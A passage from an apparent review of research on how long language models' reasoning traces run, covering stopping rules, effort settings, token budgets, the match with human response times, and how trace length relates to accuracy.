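To shorten traces, engineers have built stopping rules into the software that runs the model. Liu and Wang tried two on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The agreement rule makes the model answer after every sentence and stops when several answers in a row are the same. The learned rule uses a small network to predict from the model's activations whether the model's answer has stopped changing.

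| Problems | Accuracy of full traces | With the agreement rule | Tokens saved | With the learned rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | 35% | 38% | 37% | 38% | 48% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89% | 88% | 18% | 87% | 33% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91% | 55% | 75% | 90% | 17% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 33% | 14% | 76% | 30% | 18% |

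The agreement rule is a threshold on evidence, since it stops after a fixed number of matching answers. It fails on hard problems, probably because neighbouring forced answers are not independent. A model that has reached a plausible intermediate result will give the same wrong answer after each of the next few sentences, and the rule counts every repetition as support. The learned rule does much better, so the activations contain information that the forced answers alone do not about whether an answer will last.

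Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, used the end token's own probability. After each sentence, their software compares it with the probability of the most likely other token and stops the trace if

log(p(best other token) / p(end token)) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, Song and colleagues set τ to 0.1, so the trace stops when the end token is at least 90% as likely as the most likely alternative. They show that this is equivalent to giving the end token a small fixed bonus. Across six sets of mathematics and science problems, this rule reduced token use by 8–19% in three Qwen3 models without lowering their average accuracy. In a fourth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it reduced token use by 27%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 80%, with the largest losses on the hardest mathematics.

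A bonus this small can only matter if traces often reach points where the model is almost equally likely to stop or continue. Some of the variation in reasoning length must then come from chance, since two runs with the same confidence can differ greatly in length if one stops at such a point and the other writes "wait".

The end token can also be unlikely at a good place to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, extended several partial traces in parallel and kept those with the highest average probability per token under the model. On 100 competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its reasoning from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. Many of the short, correct traces ended where the end token was fairly improbable, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed them. Huang and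 colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop. If so, that knowledge is in the probabilities of whole traces, and a model writing a single trace cannot compare it with the alternatives.

### Effort settings

Changing a model's effort setting can test whether a threshold ends the trace, because raising a threshold should lengthen every trace, while raising a ceiling on length should lengthen only the longest ones. In the diffusion model, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 multiplies the mean time to reach it by about four at a drift rate of 1 and by about six at a drift rate of 0.5.

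*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, from arithmetic to judgements about causes. Average reasoning length was almost identical at all three settings in arithmetic and varied somewhat more on tasks with longer traces. The differences between settings were far smaller than the differences between tasks, and the tasks' ranking by trace length stayed the same. The study did not test whether the ranking of individual problems changed, although the correlation between trace length and human response time within each task was stable across settings.

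*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* used Bayes factors to test whether effort altered that correlation. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and values between 1/3 and 3 are usually considered inconclusive. The three comparisons gave 0.41 to 0.43, which lean towards no change but do not establish it. They also concern the match with human times rather than length itself. The arithmetic result is more useful here, because a higher threshold should have lengthened even those short traces. The authors conclude that training fixes how a model divides its reasoning among problems and that the effort setting only limits the total. However, they inferred this ceiling from averages, and comparing whole distributions would be a more direct test.

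In newer models, reasoning effort can greatly change the length of a reasoning trace. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two of these models on 200 questions that required them to reconstruct a sequence of six events.

| Model | Effort | Mean reasoning tokens | Sequences entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
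| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol behaves roughly as if the effort setting raised a threshold. Each step up multiplies the tokens by about 2.7 and adds 6 to 8 points of accuracy, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not fit this pattern, because its accuracy falls sharply at high effort although it writes only 9% more. It may be running out of tokens. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* had to use medium effort for this model because it ran out of tokens at high effort.

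Other recent results also show that effort settings can control output length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that effort smoothly controlled both length and accuracy on eight sets of reasoning problems. When the same model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always produced longer output, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning length never fell as effort rose, though the maximum ranged from 1,076 tokens in Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 in GPT-5.2.

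The clearest evidence against a ceiling comes from easy tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level generally cost more than the lowest, up to 42 times as much. The 42-fold difference is also too large to explain by a higher threshold. On easy problems, the diffusion model's response time and the logarithm of the odds at which it stops are both nearly proportional to the threshold. If low effort meant stopping at odds of 20 to 1 in favor of an answer, a 42-fold increase in time would mean stopping at odds of 20⁴² to 1. High effort probably adds routines such as repeated checks, which take time whether or not the answer is in doubt.

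The same study found that higher effort frequently failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. Some reversals should occur even if effort only raises a threshold. At a drift rate of 0.5, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 improves accuracy from 88% to 95%, but if the two attempts are independent, about 4% of problems would be right at the lower threshold and wrong at the higher one. Repeated runs at each setting would show whether reversals are more frequent than a higher threshold alone would produce.

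### Token budgets and urgent requests

Some services let users request a maximum number of reasoning tokens. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested several such limits and recorded how many tokens the models used on 30 short decision problems.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
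| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within the limit and used noticeably more tokens as the limit rose. The service that relayed the requests converted all three limits to the same effort level for GPT-5.1, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The requested budget was a poor measure of deliberation for all four models, since even Claude averaged only 620 tokens when allowed 8,192.

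Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning reduces cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. In a diffusion model, this would be evidence against explaining anchoring as a shift in the starting point, because more deliberation should weaken that kind of bias. With no drift and a starting point of +1, for example, the favoured answer wins 75% of the time with thresholds of ±2 but only 67% with thresholds of ±3. A bias in the drift rate would persist or grow. The evidence is limited because the study included only five anchoring problems and reasoning length varied little in most models.

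A prompt can also tell the model that the user is in a hurry, much like the Basel instructions. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) added a sentence saying this to 2,017 questions and ran six open models five times each. Output length fell by an average of 10.6% on commonsense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on graduate science. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and rose in most models on the science questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved from 59.5% to 62.4% on the science questions with 7.5% fewer tokens.

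When the Basel students hurried, they saved the most time on hard trials and their accuracy fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, as a lower threshold would predict. The language models shortened their reasoning least on the hardest questions and made no more errors overall, so the urgent prompts do not seem to have lowered a threshold. Wang and colleagues discuss a simpler possibility, that the models associate being quick with being brief. They may just have used fewer words for the same reasoning.

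### Stopping when more reasoning is not worth its cost

A different theory makes stopping depend on what further reasoning would achieve. Under rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald developed for artificial intelligence, a system should continue only while

expected value of the answer after more reasoning − value of the current answer > cost of the reasoning

A person who is 60% sure should keep thinking if a quick check would settle the matter, but should stop if nothing further is likely to help. A fixed confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both cases. *ESTAR* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models and proposes stopping when further reasoning is unlikely to overturn the current answer.

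The two theories overlap, because a fixed or falling threshold can itself be the best way to balance accuracy against time.

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested the theory on people with more than 12 million online games. For each position, they had a chess program choose a move after looking one step ahead and again after looking 15 steps ahead. They defined the benefit of computation as

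ΔU = U(move from the deep search) − U(move from the shallow search)

where U is the chance of winning according to the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. Players thought longer when the benefit was higher. In games with ten minutes per player, moves took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero, and in one-minute games about 0.67 seconds longer. The relationship was slightly stronger in better players.

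Players cannot know the benefit of thinking before they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. A higher expected benefit predicted longer thinking even in positions where the first choice turned out to be the best move.

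This agrees with the theory but doesn't rule out a threshold, because positions where a deep search changes the move are also difficult, so evidence would build up slowly. Positions with two equally good moves would be more informative. A player who can see that the moves are equally good gains nothing from further thought and should move quickly, whereas a diffusion model with a fixed threshold would have almost no drift and would take a long time.

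In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that language models also economize on reasoning, even without a reward for doing so. The models they tested had to work out which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models usually checked one pair after another when there were few variables, but with many variables they more often went through the observations and eliminated pairs, which is quicker when each observation rules out many pairs. They switched less often when the outcome followed a logical rule that let each observation rule out fewer pairs. Traces were longer for these rules and grew with the number of variables and observations.

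Choosing a suitable method is sensible, but it doesn't show that the model also stops at a sensible point. Both methods need more steps on larger problems, so the traces would lengthen even if the model didn't take the amount of computation into account. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also need to write more because it has difficulty keeping track of intermediate results.

Wang and colleagues tested models in a game where a model had to move through a grid to reach a bomb before it exploded. Each token used up game time (500 tokens took five seconds, for example). QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote less per move as time ran out, but their output stayed steady in a version with no time limit. Two other models adapted less clearly. At least some models can therefore adjust how much they write when they can see that tokens use up time, although most questions state no such penalty.

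When extra tokens carry no penalty, models seem to use them freely. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that raising an agent from high to maximum effort used 0.8 million more tokens with no measurable gain in success. Of the extra tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change and 12% to failures that became successes. The 81% alone does not prove waste, because an agent cannot know in advance which tasks will benefit. In the diffusion example, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 changes only about 8% of decisions. But an agent that weighed token use against success would not keep adding effort that brought no overall gain. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that starting at the lowest effort level and raising it only after a confirmed failure did as well as or better than constant top effort. That rule requires a way to check the answer, which a model in the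 middle of a trace usually lacks.

Open models allow a direct test of the two theories. Researchers could find points in many traces where forcing an answer gives the same confidence, and record the end token's probability at each. They could then resume reasoning from each point many times and measure how often the answer improved. If the model stopped at a fixed threshold of evidence, the end token would be about equally likely at all these points. If stopping depended on the expected benefit of continuing, the token would be more likely where further reasoning rarely improved the answer.

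A result from Jayabahu and Adeleke suggests that their model would not do well on the second prediction. Finishing the trace, rather than stopping at the best point they could identify from the model's internal confidence, turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer into a correct one on 5.1%. Reasoning past that point lowered accuracy on average, even without counting the extra tokens as a drawback, but the model usually continued.

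## Reasoning length and human response times across problems

Language models tend to write their longest reasoning traces on the problems that take people longest, even though they often keep reasoning after their answer has settled. The main evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues published in PNAS in November 2025. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison on new tasks. Critics have disputed what it means in three letters to the journal, which also published three replies.

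### The cost-of-thinking study

De Varda and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open models gave similar results. An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covers seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* adapted six of these tasks for its own experiment and lists their sizes.

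| Task | What it involves | Problems | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Short calculations | 84 | 60 (both formats) |
| Arithmetic in words | The same kind of calculation, written out | 84 | 60 (both formats) |
| Syllogisms | Deductions from two premises | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" | 84 | 310 |
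| Intuitive reasoning | Judging causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task was the ARC challenge, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* correlates the human response time for each problem with the number of tokens R1 wrote about it. Within individual tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 and averaged 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 means that one quantity accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across tasks, the correlation between average response time and average token count was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC the most.

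De Varda and Fedorenko, the study's senior researcher, told MIT News that the match is one way the models think like people, but doesn't mean the models recreate human intelligence. They don't know whether the models represent information as the brain does. De Varda also said that reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't happen in the words.

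### What seven averages can show

The correlation of 0.97 is based on seven points. If the tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. But the researchers chose the tasks to differ in how demanding they are, and most people could guess that grid puzzles take longer than short sums. ARC is also an extreme point, which can raise a correlation considerably when there are so few others. However, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* left ARC out and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks in GPT-OSS models.

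Averaging by task also removes the differences between problems of the same kind. A model that wrote 100 tokens for every sum, 1,000 for every syllogism and 10,000 for every grid puzzle could reach a correlation close to 1 across tasks, even though it wrote no more for hard sums than for easy ones. The within-task correlations are therefore better evidence that the models adjust their reasoning length to the difficulty of individual problems.

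*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* shows how much averaging can raise the correlation between human response time and reasoning length. In the experiment, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. For single decisions, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the model. Averaging over decisions with the same kinds of offensive language in the two posts raised it to between 0.85 and 0.93.

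There were 28 such groups, with nearly a thousand decisions in each on average. Averaging over that many decisions removes most of the variation from slow readers, distracted participants and chance differences between traces. The high correlation means that the kinds of decision that slow people down also lengthen the traces. The length of one trace is still a poor guide to how long one person will take, since it accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation at that level.

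Another strength of the experiment is that the difficulty of each pair was set in advance. When both posts contained the same slur, so that neither stood out as worse, people took about 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. Human response times and reasoning length were also correlated among pairs with different slurs, at 0.72 to 0.88.

### Removing the effect of problem length

A long problem takes people longer to read, and a model may write more about it simply because there is more to discuss. Reading belongs to non-decision time, so a correlation that comes from reading would say little about reasoning. Researchers can remove this effect with a partial correlation. If x is reasoning length, y is human response time and z is the length of the problem, the partial correlation is

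(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. If it had a correlation of 0.5 with reasoning length, it would produce a correlation of about 0.33 between human time and reasoning length even if the two had nothing else in common. The partial correlation would then be zero.

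Each of the study's 160 puzzles gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two explanations better accounts for what happened in between. The 120 participants each answered 40 puzzles. After controlling for problem length, the correlation between human time and reasoning length ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with R1 at 0.33. Even the highest correlation leaves most of the variation in human times unexplained, but part of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for about 35% of the predictable variation.

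These figures come from one greedy run per puzzle. Averaging many runs at the recommended temperature raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The rise for R1 was smaller and could have been due to chance. Studies that use a single trace per problem, as many do, may therefore underestimate the correlation.

The paper compares its results with the correlations in de Varda's study, which were 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. The correlation of 0.27 is below the range of 0.34 to 0.89 reported elsewhere, perhaps because it includes a similar correction for problem length. If so, problem length explains some of the original correlation on at least one task.

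When told to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, also wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer. Its partial correlation was 0.20, and the difference from R1's was small enough to be due to chance. Training a model to reason may strengthen this correlation, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

### A task on which the match fails

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no consistent relation between how many reasoning tokens models used and how difficult people found the same questions. They ran two experiments with invented Italian words, and each experiment had 60 native speakers and 50 questions. In the first, participants saw a real word, such as "alcolismo", and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. The researchers measured difficulty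 by how long people took and how evenly they split between the options. They counted reasoning tokens in R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

In the first experiment, neither model's judgments about these words matched those of individual participants significantly more often than chance, whereas a much simpler program that compares groups of letters matched them 66% of the time. The models' agreement with participants was higher in the second experiment, but still below 60%.

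The models' answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question three times under each set of instructions. A model that guessed at random between two options would give the same answer all three times on 25% of questions. For o4-mini the figure was 16% to 32%, and for R1 it was 32% to 52%. If a model has little basis for choosing, we have no reason to expect longer traces on the questions that people find harder. Trace length probably matches human response times only when the same questions are difficult for both the model and people.

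The story puzzles fit this explanation. Participants were right on 82.5% of the puzzles that R1 got right but only 47.8% of those it got wrong, so R1 and the participants had trouble with many of the same puzzles.

### Whether the trace has to describe the reasoning

Yueqing Hu, who also co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued in a letter that a reasoning trace may be "performative scaffolding", meaning that its tokens help the model produce the text that follows but do not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. If so, the number of tokens may not measure how much work the answer took.

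De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to reflect how much work the reasoning took. People's accounts of how they solved a problem are often unreliable too. This seems right, since human response times are useful even though they have no content. But the argument also requires length to depend on the work of reaching an answer, and a large part of many traces comes after the commitment point. If models check hard problems for longer than easy ones, total length could closely follow human response times even though much of it is not decision time.

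### Whether longer traces do any work

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the extra tokens affect accuracy. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They then compared 12 sums with one- and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, they also objected that models write long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2.

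In reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that the traces are linked to accuracy and that they lengthen with the complexity of a problem. They put the long traces for trivial sums down to a floor effect, in which traces stop getting shorter once a problem is easy enough. They also compared four pairs of easier and harder arithmetic problems:

- addition and subtraction
- sums without and with a carry
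- two numbers and three numbers
- one-digit and two-digit numbers

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* repeated these comparisons with two GPT-OSS models and found that they used more tokens on the harder kind of problem in 47 of 48 cases. The 48 cases are weaker evidence than 48 separate comparisons would be, because they are 16 comparisons at three effort settings, and effort hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces. Still, the direction is very consistent, and Vankov's 12 sums may have been too few to reveal a modest difference.

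The accuracy result is harder to interpret because flat accuracy on easy problems is compatible with a threshold. In a diffusion model with a drift rate of 3, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 doubles the response time but improves accuracy only from 99.8% to almost 100%. Similarly, a person who takes longer over 3 + 4 will not get it right more often. But if a model can answer just as well with no trace, it does not need the trace to reach the answer, so the length of the trace cannot be the time the answer took to work out.

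### Imitation or reward

Vankov and colleagues suggested that the models learned the correlation from their training data. If harder problems come with longer worked solutions there, a model can learn to write more about hard-looking problems without needing the extra tokens to solve them.

One test is to compare distilled models with their teachers. Developers train a distilled model to reproduce the traces of another reasoning model, its teacher, without the reinforcement learning that the teacher had. Hu and others made this comparison. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the distilled models, although the distilled models still wrote long traces.

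The distilled models should have kept more of the match if copying were enough to produce it, but distilled models are usually smaller than their teachers and so may find different problems hard. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models, most of which wrote more as problems got harder. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, wrote more on easier language problems. This could be due to its size, its training, or both. Comparing a distilled model with a teacher of the same size would separate the two effects.

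The content moderation experiment is also relevant to this explanation. The models wrote more about close comparisons, even though the posts were newly invented and similar in length and the choices had no correct answer for reinforcement learning to reward. The models are unlikely to have memorized a suitable length for these posts, but they may have learned a general habit of writing more when two options are close, which *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* accepts as a possibility. R1-Zero, which learned without examples of reasoning, might be useful to test, although its base model was presumably trained on many worked solutions.

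### More evidence or more steps

The third critic, Marin Dujmović, compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical fact worth explaining, and that they meant it at the "rational" level. That is, people and models may both put more effort into problems that demand it, whatever happens inside them. This is a reasonable defence of the original finding, but it gives up the claim about the process that produces the times, which an accumulation account would need.

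Addition problems show why the correlation between reasoning length and human response time cannot identify the underlying process. People take longer to add three numbers than two, and GPT-OSS models write longer reasoning. The simplest explanation is that adding three numbers takes two additions instead of one. But an evidence-accumulation model could also explain this result if each extra number makes the total less certain, which lowers the drift rate.

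Suppose a model has no threshold and writes 40 tokens plus 30 more for each addition. One imaginary person also works step by step and takes 1 second plus 1 more for each addition. A second imaginary person decides by diffusion with a threshold of 2 and a drift rate that starts at 2 and halves with each extra number.

| Numbers to add | Model's tokens | Time of the step-by-step person | Time of the diffusion person |
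|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 130 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 160 | 5 | 3.70 |

The model's token counts correlate at 1 with the first person's response times and at 0.995 with the second person's. Real data are far too noisy to tell the two correlations apart. Any account in which harder problems take more work predicts a high correlation, even if the person and the model work in different ways.

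Both accounts predict more errors on slower problems, so error rates do not distinguish them either. If each addition goes wrong 2% of the time, accuracy falls from 98% with two numbers to 92% with five. Accuracy also falls in the diffusion model as the drift rate drops.

The other arithmetic comparisons have the same weakness. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* relies partly on the effect of carrying, which slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. But a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other do not establish that the effect differs between formats. Even a real difference would not favour accumulation, because a carry is an extra step.

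The content moderation experiment looks more promising for an accumulation account because, as in the dot-motion task, the amount of material stays roughly the same and only the difference between the options changes. But a simple step-by-step method would also take longer on the close pairs. It could compare the slurs first and consider the replies and the number of likes only if the slurs were equally bad. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces did mention such secondary details more often when both posts contained the same slur.

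To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to vary the strength of the evidence and the number of steps separately. Xue and colleagues did this with letter counting, and their results favoured the account based on steps. But a simple count of steps does not fit every result. The Decoder reports that when researchers joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems into single questions, no model's effort on the joint question matched the sum of its efforts on the two parts. Some mismatch is expected if every trace includes a fixed number of tokens, such as the 40 in the example, because the joint question adds them only once. Researchers can also test the accounts by running one problem repeatedly, because the length of the trace varies while the question and the work it requires stay the same.

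## Reasoning length and accuracy on the same problem

When a language model attempts one problem ten times, its reasoning traces differ in length although the question stays the same. Repeated attempts can therefore show how length relates to accuracy without differences between problems getting in the way. Many studies of longer reasoning measure something else. There are three curves of accuracy against reasoning length:

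- The across-problem curve pools traces from many problems, each of which ran to its natural end.
- The same-problem curve compares repeated attempts at one problem, also at their natural lengths.
- The imposed-length curve comes from experiments in which researchers decide how long the model reasons, for example by stopping it after 1,000 tokens.

### How the curves can disagree

Suppose a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and finishes the easy ones after 1,000 tokens and the hard ones after 4,000. If researchers stop it early on a hard problem, it has to answer from partial work. These invented figures show how often it would be right.

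| Problems | Natural length | Stopped at 1,000 tokens | Stopped at 2,000 | Stopped at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 4,000 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All | | 58% | 68% | 78% |

Stopping every trace at 1,000 tokens would cut overall accuracy from 78% to 58%, so the higher accuracy of short finished traces (95%, against 60% for long ones) is not a reason to make the model write less. The across-problem curve falls while the imposed-length curve rises. The table gives no information about the same-problem curve, which depends on whether the longer of two attempts at one hard problem is more or less likely to succeed.

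An ordinary diffusion model can give all three curves different shapes. In the earlier example with drift rates of 1 and 0.25 and a threshold of 2, the across-problem curve falls because the participant answers the easy half faster and more accurately. The same-problem curve is flat because right and wrong answers to one problem take equally long. The third curve rises. If the participant has no threshold and must answer at a set time, accuracy over all the problems increases from 72% at time 1 to 83% at time 4.

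### Across problems

Across problems, accuracy usually falls as responses get longer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found on six sets of mathematics problems that longer responses were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because the model ran out of tokens, but the pattern also held for responses that finished well below the limit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 25 models on the CogniLoad reasoning benchmark, excluding responses that hit a limit. Wrong answers used 23% more tokens than right ones on average. GPT-5 averaged 11,856 tokens on wrong answers and 6,370 on right ones. On questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found errors concentrated among extremely long responses,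 most clearly on the hardest of three benchmarks.

Difficulty alone could explain much of the link between long traces and wrong answers. In the problems Jayabahu and Adeleke used for training, even the correct answers ranged from about 2,342 tokens on easy problems to 7,365 on hard ones. Hard problems also produce more errors, so longer traces will tend to be wrong more often whether or not length itself reduces accuracy.

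The curve is much steeper for some models than for others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected three traces per model for each of 150 competition mathematics problems and sorted each model's 450 traces into ten groups by length.

| Model | Accuracy in the best group | Accuracy in the longest group | Mean length of the longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 44% | 4,525 words |
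| R1-Distill-7B | 91% | 24% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 73% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84% | 8,898 words |

Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long trace is a sign that R1 is having difficulty with the problem, whereas QwQ and Qwen3 write long traces as a matter of style. But the token limit could account for part of the steep drop in accuracy if it cut off many of the longest traces from R1 and its distilled version before they reached an answer. Those traces averaged about 4,600 words for both models, which in mathematical text could be close to the paper's stated limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit can't have applied to all four models in the same way, because Qwen3's longest traces averaged more than 8,192 words and a word is normally at least one token.

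### Repeated attempts at one problem

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) used two models with 1.5 billion parameters to sample ten answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. It then ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so the questions are equally hard at every rank.

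When the ten attempts at each question were ordered from shortest to longest, accuracy generally rose briefly and then fell. It peaked at the second-shortest attempt in two of the four combinations of model and problem set, and at the fourth-shortest in another. In the last combination, accuracy was highest on the shortest attempt and only declined from there. In every combination, the shortest attempt was correct on more than 60% of questions.

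These averages include many questions on which length makes no difference. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each attempt's length relative to the correct attempts at the same question. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easy questions and low at all lengths on the hardest ones. It had a clear peak only on questions that the model solved some of the time, and that peak was at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt.

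In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On average, wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by 5,541 tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 and 5,910 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter version. A few very long traces can inflate these averages, but the direction agrees with Su's rankings, which give such traces much less weight.

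Long attempts seem to fail mostly because they followed a worse plan, rather than because of the extra words. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B. The paper then compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out. Across the independently trained reasoning models it tested, the difference in accuracy between the longer and shorter versions shrank to about half a percentage point on competition mathematics.

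### When researchers impose the length

Stopping a trace early usually lowers accuracy. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped traces at fixed token counts and made the model answer immediately. If a trace had already ended, they kept its original answer. On 500 questions with up to ten options each, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Complete traces scored 76.8%. In a separate check, replacing the reasoning with an equally long passage about another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the model was using the trace's content about the question.

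The accuracy of the traces still running at each point stayed flat or moved unevenly, because the model had already finished most of the questions it found easy. On a set of graduate science questions, fewer than a fifth of Qwen3-14B's traces were still running at 8,192 tokens. Comparing these late traces with earlier ones is misleading because it brings back the differences in difficulty that a fixed stopping point is meant to remove.

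Asking a model for a certain length of reasoning is also different from imposing it, because the model may not comply. When Verma requested 256 tokens of reasoning, the model wrote 433. When Carlon and colleagues announced limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on the science questions grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. An instruction to reason concisely and have a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on the 500 multiple-choice questions. More traces had finished by then, and the unfinished ones also gave somewhat better answers.

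Carlon and colleagues also compared complete low- and medium-effort traces from GPT-OSS with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. The complete traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. A threshold would also make the complete traces more accurate, because decisions that end at a threshold are more accurate than decisions interrupted after the same average time. However, a classifier could identify the effort setting with 70% accuracy from the first 64 tokens of a trace, so the setting changes how the model reasons from the start, as well as when it stops.

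Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured how accuracy changes with reasoning length in two ways on the same tasks. They ranked five attempts at each question by length, and they separately varied the effort setting or the requested number of tokens. On logic puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell with length among repeated attempts but rose with the effort setting. Inferring the effect of more reasoning from the repeated attempts alone would therefore have given the wrong direction for this model on these puzzles.

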